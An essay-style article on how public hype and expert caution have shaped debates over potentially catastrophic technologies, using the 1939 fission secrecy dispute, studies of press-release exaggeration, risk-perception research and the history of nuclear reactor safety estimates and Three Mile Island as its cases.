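# Public hype and expert caution in debates over technologies that may threaten humanity

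## What hype and caution mean and how they affect each other

Over the past century, scientists, companies and campaigners have warned that new technologies could end human civilisation. The earliest warnings concerned atomic energy, and later ones concerned engineered organisms, self-replicating machines, particle colliders and artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject call such a danger an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases, and the public has had to rely on what experts, promoters and reporters say. Much of this has been hype, meaning public claims about a technology's promise or danger that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Many experts have responded with caution. But caution can mean two different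 things, and the physicists who first faced the prospect of an atomic bomb disagreed about which the situation called for.

### The fission dispute of 1939

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned of nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split in two and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in New York without a post, realized that if the split also released neutrons, they could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the idea from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell this to Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist.

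Fermi's response to Szilard's concern about a chain reaction was "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* (1969). When Szilard and Rabi asked why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard was involved in the dispute and told the story long afterwards, but letters and cables from 1939 confirm that the two men were divided.

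Fermi's attitude was reticence, or caution about claims, which means an expert is reluctant to state an alarming conclusion before the evidence is strong. Szilard's was precaution, or caution about actions, which means restricting an activity before anyone has shown it to be dangerous. Whether reticence is justified depends on how probable the claim is, while the case for precaution also depends on the size of the loss and on whether the restriction would work. If *p* is the probability of the danger, *L* the loss, *r* the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and *C* the burden it imposes, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Rabi's remark about dying was about *L*. Much of the later argument was about *r*, because Fermi and others doubted that secrecy could work at all.

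One person can hold both attitudes. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought it hard or impossible to hide important results from military experts. Drawing on the participants' papers, the historian Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Bohr nevertheless agreed to go along with Szilard's plan.

The plan began badly. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was likely to look for the same neutrons. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that a cable would follow if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and other matters but did not mention secrecy. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia, as did Fermi's group, and both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller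 then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority. Meanwhile, Joliot's group had waited some weeks for the cable, concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea, and published its detection of neutrons in *Nature*.

A chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons per fission, which was still unpublished, so Szilard's circle tried again. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing and share manuscripts only among cooperating laboratories. Leading British physicists, the editor of the *Physical Review* and a competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised support.

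The French refused to withhold their results, partly because of press reports. In February Science Service, an American news agency, had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium, and in March it wrongly described the French result as a confirmation of that work. The Carnegie neutrons were a late by-product of fission and of little use to anyone designing a bomb, but to the French it seemed that the secret was already out. Joliot's group also doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact that, as far as they could tell, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were urging. And they feared that they would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power if others published first. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days physicists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments.

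Physicists did achieve secrecy a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the department, sided with Szilard this time. German physicists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American laboratories published on the subject, without any government involvement.

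Szilard was right about the bomb, but his mistakes along the way are a good argument for reticence. He had earlier hoped to get a chain reaction from beryllium and then from indium, and neither worked. In the spring of 1939 he and Fermi believed that uranium in ordinary water would sustain one, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out the mistake. If Szilard had announced each of these ideas to the newspapers, he would have raised several false alarms before the true one.

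### Hype in both directions

Fermi kept quiet because the evidence was thin and Szilard because it was dangerous, but to an outsider the two kinds of caution looked the same. Newspapers wrote about fission freely. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) followed the coverage through the year in *Nuclear Fission*. At the end of April 1939, physicists meeting in Washington debated whether a chain reaction in uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, could wreck a city, and some of them stressed how unlikely such an explosion was. A week later, William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. He also called it a "philosopher's stone" that would open up the vast energy of the atom.

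Laurence's hole was hype about danger and the philosopher's stone was hype about promise, but both assumed that the new technology was enormously powerful. The two kinds of hype often share this assumption. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston told a British audience that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive a liner across the Atlantic and back. In the same address he considered whether the process might detonate all the water on earth, though he thought the chance too remote to take seriously. Someone who fears a technology can therefore end up repeating its promoters' claims about what it can do, a habit for which the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype". A hyped claim is not necessarily false. Laurence was badly wrong about the hole, but six years later a single uranium-235 bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

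Promoters have reason to raise expectations because they need money long before they have anything to sell. The sociology of expectations, a branch of social science, studies this. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that ventures rely most on promise before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investors must keep paying. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. If an engineer says that a technique is feasible and a ministry funds a project on that basis, the project acquires staff, deadlines and foreign rivals. The engineer must now deliver what was only a possibility, and the rivals' governments feel obliged to match it. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe such promise-requirement cycles, in which promises lead to funding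 and projects.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as part of how innovation works, because they attract investment and give scattered organisations something to plan around. If this is right, people can honestly promise more than the evidence supports, and the investment they attract can help make the promise come true by paying for the missing evidence. This counts in hype's favour only where effort can supply what is missing. Investment could not have made indium sustain a chain reaction, for example.

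Both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts circulate. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about artificial intelligence have done so well in the media, and links their popularity to how governments and firms direct and fund research.

### From laboratory to headline

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined where scientific claims become exaggerated on their way to the public, a problem usually blamed on reporters. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the journal article behind each release and 668 news stories about the same research. They judged exaggeration by comparison with the journal article. For example, if researchers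 reported that wine drinkers had more cancer, and the press officer wrote that wine causes cancer, the release counted as exaggerated. They used the same method for advice to readers and for conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, after an exaggerated release | News stories containing it, after a release without it |
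|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, the odds that a news story exaggerated were about 20 times higher when the press release had done so (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 51). Sumner and colleagues point out that these figures are correlations. The press officer and the reporter might each have exaggerated independently because the paper's findings were easy to overstate. But science reporters rely heavily on press releases, and scientists normally approve a release before it goes out. In a small survey by the same team, a surprising number of scientists said that their own releases claimed more than they thought was justified. This is fairly direct evidence that experts say more in public than they believe in private, on everyday subjects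 that don't involve threats to humanity.

Later work supports most of these findings. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, got broadly similar results for releases from journals. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a replication also titled *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, studied British university releases from 2014 and 2015. They again found that news stories were more often exaggerated when the release was, both for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for non-human research (72% against 9%), but they no longer found this link for advice. They suspect that their measure of exaggerated advice was poor, since it would count a press officer's sensible warning against eating too much chocolate as exaggeration.

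It is less clear than press officers tend to assume that exaggeration helps a release get news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims got some coverage, against 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%. A Dutch team, however, found that exaggerated releases were about one and a half times as likely to make the news. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) described an experiment with 312 releases that nine press offices sent them before publication. For a random selection, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on what the study could show about causes, or both. Whether or not they had tried to correct the claims, 55% of releases made the news. The test was weak because many releases in the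 comparison group used careful wording anyway, but it gave no sign that caution reduces a university's news coverage.

The habit of overstating causes in press releases may also be able to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports causal overstatements in 28% of relevant releases in early 2014 and 13% a year later, after the original study had drawn wide attention. But the rate in 2011 was 19%, so the early 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

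All of this concerns health news and applies only partly to existential risks. A warning of catastrophe seldom starts as a single journal article that a reader could check the headline against. Laurence, for example, made stronger claims than the physicists of 1939 without the help of a press office.

### Why some fears spread

People fear some dangers much more than others that kill more of them, and exaggeration alone does not explain why. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Researchers asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether those exposed can control it and whether it kills many at once. These qualities tended to go together, and statistical analysis reduced most of them to two factors. One was how unfamiliar and hard to observe a hazard is, and the other was dread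 risk, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. Dread predicted laypeople's fear best, while experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous and experts ranked it twentieth.

The public may have been irrational about ordinary hazards, but expected deaths are an unreliable measure of the risk from a disaster that has never occurred. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance comes to 800,000. Records of past accidents cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth. People can therefore dread a real danger that the experts' death counts leave out, but they can just as easily dread one that does not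 exist.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues, describes how the public response to a risk grows or shrinks. After an accident or a published warning, scientists, reporters, officials and campaigners pass on the news, each selecting from it, interpreting it and making the risk sound bigger or smaller. The response depends partly on how many reports there are, how dramatic they are, and whether experts disagree openly, which can make the public more uneasy. People then act on what they have heard by avoiding a product, selling a house or demanding a law. These actions cause further harm, sometimes to firms and technologies that had nothing to do with the original event, and they make more news. The same process can also shrink a response, as it long did for radon gas in homes. The framework describes cases after the fact and offers no way to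 calculate how large the public response should have been.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). Psychologists had found that people judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. When someone raises an alarm, people who know little about the matter treat the talk about it as evidence and repeat it. Others have doubts but keep them private to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Each repetition brings the alarm to mind more easily, which makes it seem more plausible. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this process can start such a cascade on purpose.

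A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg (2026) made this point in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* about a resignation from the AI company Anthropic that drew far more attention than similar ones before it. The larger audience was not evidence that this warning was more credible than the earlier ones.

Warnings from several experts are stronger evidence of danger when the experts reach their judgments independently. Suppose that an informed person is twice as likely to voice alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. If ten such people voice alarm independently, the odds that the danger is real are multiplied by 2 to the power of 10, or about a thousand. If nine of them are only copying the first, the odds double. A newspaper reader sees ten worried people in both cases. The same reasoning applies to experts who reassure the public because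 another expert did, so it is useful to know how many of them looked at the evidence for themselves.

### How hype changes what experts say

Hype also affects the experts themselves, most plainly through money. A scientist whose laboratory is funded because of a promise has reason to repeat it and to publish early, as Joliot's group did. Fear can bring in money as well. In 1939 the Union Carbide and Carbon Company refused to lend Szilard even $2,000 worth of graphite. Early in 1940 the American military, which was chiefly interested in an explosive, provided $6,000. An expert who learns that sponsors fund work that seems dangerous may start to stress danger, perhaps without noticing, which makes it hard to judge a warning from someone whose budget depends on it.

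Hype can also push experts the other way, by annoying them into rebutting it. In 1932, newspapers greeted an experiment in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory as the start of a new era of prosperity for all. The next year Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that talk of using atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "moonshine". Badash and colleagues think irritation at wild speculation probably provoked the remark. Rutherford had been freer with such ideas in 1903, when he playfully suggested to a colleague that a suitable detonator might set off a wave of disintegration through all matter. The colleague published the suggestion.

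Rutherford's moonshine remark was accurate about the methods of 1933, which used far more energy than they released. But he was responding to newspaper headlines, and his rebuttal did not account for fission, a process nobody had predicted. The remark did set Szilard thinking about chain reactions. Szilard soon took a first, unworkable scheme to Rutherford, and later told Teller that he had been thrown out of the office.

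When a subject has a reputation for fantasy, careful researchers may avoid it, which leaves it to enthusiasts and confirms the reputation. This effect is the hardest to measure because the research is never done. Szilard met something like it at Columbia. Wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before they would pay for his neutron experiment, and an inventor of modest means lent him the $2,000 to rent radium for the experiment, which took one afternoon. The university gave him permission to work there for only three months. Szilard did not know why, but guessed that the idea was "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable".

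Szilard believed that most scientists' real fear is making fools of themselves, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Researchers who study climate science have since proposed that scientists as a group lean towards less alarming estimates, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Such a fear would weigh most on people early in their careers, as Szilard also recognized. In 1940 he proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back their papers.

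Szilard used Albert Einstein's reputation to get his warning heard. In March 1939 Fermi had described the possibilities of uranium to Navy officers in what Szilard's reminiscences call "his cautious way", and the Navy responded by offering $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution, which turned the money down. In August Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt plainly that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and Einstein signed it. Roosevelt set up a committee in October. Einstein had never heard of a nuclear chain reaction until Szilard explained it to him that summer, but his name brought the subject to the White House. Badash and colleagues believe that an American bomb project would probably have come about without the letter.

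## Civil nuclear power, 1954 to 2026

After the war, governments and companies set out to generate electricity with the chain reaction that Szilard had imagined. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel contains too little uranium-235. Even the worst accidents that official American studies considered would come nowhere near causing human extinction. But many people associated reactors with the bomb, and experts who wanted to reassure them had to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened.

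### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the American agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In September 1954 he told an audience of science writers that their children would probably enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also forecast much longer lives and an end to regional famines.

The phrase later embarrassed the nuclear industry, and some of its defenders argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei and was then the subject of a secret AEC programme. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, examined this defence in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. Both the speech and the suggestions staff had sent Strauss for it dealt with fission. A few days later, reporters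 asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, since a serious government body should not make predictions. People repeated the phrase without this qualification. William Laurence, who had written about the hundred-mile hole in 1939, was in the audience and featured the phrase in articles and a book. He added that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

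Electricity companies quickly objected. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, somebody would have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion that would make bills harder to explain. Few people remember that those who knew most about the price of electricity rejected the hype in public.

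In June 1956, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, Strauss attacked proposals in Congress for a large government-funded construction programme and denied that the United States was in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union. The AEC nevertheless paid for most of the first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act limited total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors without such protection.

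### The worst accident

While Congress was considering the act, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. The AEC responded in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. It described a reactor losing its cooling water, followed by the failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building. It estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage, more than twelve times the new limit on liability.

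The report called this accident extremely unlikely, but based this only on a poll of experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimated deaths without the odds. According to *Time* magazine, the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

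In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping for better results. The results were worse because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists the new estimates as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

The AEC tried to put these numbers in context by also estimating the probability of a major accident. A contractor with very little operating data could say only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that allowed for up to two a year. A second method, which mixed failure data with judgment, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per reactor per year. Wellock points out that even at the pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one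 accident. The regulatory staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

In 1969 a consultant warned that a reactor might fail to shut itself down after a routine disturbance. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, put the odds of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Engineers inside the government recognised this as hype about safety, but they said so in internal memoranda, while the public heard that serious accidents were not credible.

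In 1966 advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission realised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through the steel vessel and breach the containment building, so the commission could no longer rely on the building to stop every release. The scenario became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the core would keep melting its way down to China. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then experts could say that even the worst accident would do the public no harm. Afterwards they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about, and for that they needed a credible estimate of how likely one was.

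### The Rasmussen report

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a study of reactor accident risks. Its leaders wanted good publicity, and one official hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, remembered the failed update and said of the new study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey gave way in 1973, when a lawyer's threat to sue forced the AEC to release the old update and Rasmussen, who had hardly begun the detailed work, roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million. That September Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

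His method combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. To find the chance that a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, a technique that Bell Laboratories had devised for the American missile programme. It starts with the system's failure and works back through the possible causes to pump failures, valve failures and human errors for which there are records. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both must happen for the system to fail, and adds them if either is enough, an approximation that is accurate when the probabilities are small.

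Suppose, for example, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and that either of two pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose that both pumps depend on a single power cable, which fails one time in 1,000. Cooling then fails about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, so the core melts once in roughly 900,000 reactor-years. An analyst who overlooks the cable will underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven, even if the arithmetic is correct. Engineers call a failure like the cable's, which disables both pumps, a common-cause failure. Such failures are hard to count because the analyst has to think of them first.

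The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. It put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, so a country with 100 reactors could expect about one every 200 years. This was much higher than the one in a million that the commissioners had been led to expect, and Wellock thinks it surprised even Rasmussen. The study also found that a melt would most likely kill no one. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than from the huge pipe breaks that engineers had designed their safety systems around.

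The executive summary, which was the only part most people read, stressed a different result. It compared 100 reactors with other dangers.

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
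| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |

For someone living near a reactor, the summary put the yearly chance of dying in an accident there at one in five billion. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. The summary also estimated that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, or some 5,000 over thirty years. The comparison with meteorites included none of these cases. A footnote explained that the summary had no matching figures on long-term harm from other disasters.

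The comparison also set a figure based on records of airline crashes against one that depended entirely on the fault trees, because no reactor accident was known to have killed a thousand people. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that the margins of error were too narrow.

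Their reasons were that data on many components were scarce, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to risk as the study claimed. Other faults exaggerated the danger. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising, although they had done so successfully during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Nobody could say how far these errors cancelled out. Lewis explained in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty but had no reason to think it had misjudged the risk in either direction.

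The industry's own reviewers partly agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the power companies' research institute, concluded that the study had probably overestimated the risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In 1975 the NRC had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. The NRC accepted that the summary played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the estimates, and that the study had evaded some valid criticisms. It no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, which left the public without an official estimate. It sensibly told its staff to go on using fault trees to compare one design or accident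 with another, because an error common to both matters less in a comparison.

### Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant and the company's attempts to hide it, opened on 16 March 1979. In one scene an expert says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the second of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building stayed intact.

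A small leak made worse by human error was the kind of accident that Rasmussen's study had identified as a main source of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. The accident was also a rough test of the study's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Between 50 and 70 American reactors were running in the three and a half years after the study's publication. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt in that time was about one per cent. If the true rate was five times higher, the upper limit of the study's margin of error, the chance was about five per cent. One accident cannot refute the estimate, but it makes the higher rates more plausible.

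For several days nobody could reliably tell the public what was happening. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, at first played down the accident. On the third day officials in Washington misinterpreted a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. Over the weekend some NRC experts feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, until others established that it contained too little oxygen to burn. Well over 100,000 people left the area.

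The measured release was small. According to the NRC, the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray. The NRC also found that nobody at the edge of the site could have received more than 100 millirem, roughly a year's natural background radiation. Neither dose would cause a detectable rise in cancer.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The commission also investigated the press. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that neither the company nor the NRC had a plan for informing the public. The company was slow to confirm bad news and lost its credibility within three days. The reactor's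 manufacturer decided to say nothing, even when its officials believed others were giving out false information. Many reporters had no scientific background and struggled with radiation figures and the odds of a meltdown, about which their sources were also unsure.

The commission found that the sources quoted in the coverage made more reassuring statements than alarming ones about the state of the accident, and it did not conclude that the press had stirred up a panic. Counting quotations is an imperfect measure of how alarming the coverage was, because readers who no longer trust the company will discount its reassurances. Of 42 newspapers surveyed, the vast majority reported the accident much as the news agencies and television networks did, but a few gave a more frightening and misleading impression through their headlines, graphics and choice of material. The confusion began with the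 officials, and the newspapers mostly passed it on. If anything, the local press had reported too little before the accident, since it did not follow up the difficulties at the new reactor that the company had mentioned in its weekly press releases.

### Expert opinion and the experts in the news

The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter made the best-known case that journalists misled the public about what experts thought. They summarised it in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor shortly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Before the disaster, they had polled 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, chosen at random from biographical directories. About six considered American nuclear plants safe for every one who did not, and two in three were willing to live near a reactor.

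Rothman and Lichter also analysed major news coverage of nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983. Among the experts cited, critics of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in news magazines and five to one on television. If both counts are right, the ratio of critics to supporters was thirty times higher on television than among scientists. Rothman and Lichter attributed part of the difference to where scientists published. Opponents of nuclear power wrote less for academic journals than their colleagues did, but much more for the general public.

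*Nuclear Power* (Cohen and Lichter, 1983) reports an earlier survey of people who made or influenced nuclear policy. Of the 472 who were sent questionnaires in October 1980, 274 replied, and the paper compares their answers with those of 279 energy scientists. Among both the scientists and the outside experts in the policy group, 95% supported nuclear power and about 70% wanted to develop it rapidly. All the leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups wanted to halt it. Support did not always mean high expectations, as only 28% of the NRC's officials thought that fission would contribute much to the country's energy by 2000.

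These surveys have weaknesses. Of the 274 decision makers, 127 worked in the nuclear industry and only 12 led activist groups, so the totals for the whole sample mean little. The "outside experts" included consultants at firms that served the industry and scientists at national laboratories that worked on reactors. People who doubt a technology are less likely to make a career in it, and doubters who do may come to share their colleagues' confidence. This bias applies less to the sample of 1,000, which covered scientists more broadly.

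The comparison with the news has a different problem, because reporters do not choose sources to represent a profession. A story about a safety dispute needs a critic. Lichter and Rothman named two critics as regulars on the evening news, a congressman and a spokesman for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Neither was a scientist. Viewers may have taken such people for typical experts, but a count of appearances cannot establish that.

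Other polls suggest that the central finding was right. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) reports two polls from 1987. In the first, 72% of 500 randomly chosen scientists rated the safety of nuclear plants highly. In the second, *Scientific American* asked its subscribers the same questions, and 65% of the scientists and 69% of the engineers rated safety highly. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 65% of American scientists wanted more nuclear plants, compared with 45% of the public. Most scientists have supported nuclear power for decades, though always by a smaller margin than energy specialists.

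It is less clear how much weight their support for nuclear power deserves as evidence about the risk of accidents. Few of the scientists polled had studied reactor safety themselves, and Lewis's group, which spent a year on the question, could not say whether the best available estimate of that risk was too high or too low. But if the alternative was coal, a scientist could reasonably support nuclear power without knowing the probability of a meltdown.

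*Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) argued that concern about new technologies was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society, and that journalists' own ideology influenced their coverage. Cohen and Lichter had found that activists ranked moral and social questions above technical ones, which fits this account. The finding is equally consistent with the view that activists cared about who bears a risk and who decides on it, questions that fault trees do not address. Both explanations concern critics' motives, which have no bearing on whether a reactor's equipment will fail.

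### Fear or cost

Supporters of nuclear power often argue that exaggerated fear blocked one of the safest sources of energy. Death rates support the claim about safety. Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, which is about the same as for wind and solar. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 Americans use in a year, counting homes and businesses.) The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but it counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl, whose eventual toll is disputed. Some critics of nuclear power have estimated up to 60,000. Since the world's reactors have produced around 100,000 terawatt-hours, a toll of 60,000 would add about 0.6 to the nuclear rate, leaving it far below the rate for gas.

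In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the electricity. This assumption is plausible for the 1970s and 1980s, when wind and solar power barely existed, although some countries might have used less electricity or built more dams. By the same reasoning, public fear of nuclear power caused deaths wherever it led to a coal plant being built instead of a reactor. Air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people than nuclear power did but got less attention, as the research on dread risk would predict.

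The number of reactors that fear prevented is harder to estimate. Cohen and Lichter noted that American utilities had ordered no new plants since Three Mile Island, but orders had already collapsed before the accident, from about forty in 1973 to two in 1978, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast. Utilities had also cancelled dozens of reactors by then. Public support fell much less than orders did, and most Americans were still in favour before the accident. In a Harris poll of October 1978, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one, down from three to one a few years before, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*.

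Cost still limits construction even where public opinion is favourable. The two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The Breakthrough Institute favours nuclear power, and its review of fifty years of opinion research, *Nuclear Cognition*, finds that the public overestimates the dangers but that most Americans seldom think about the subject. A public this indifferent would probably not have stopped the industry if reactors had been cheap to build.

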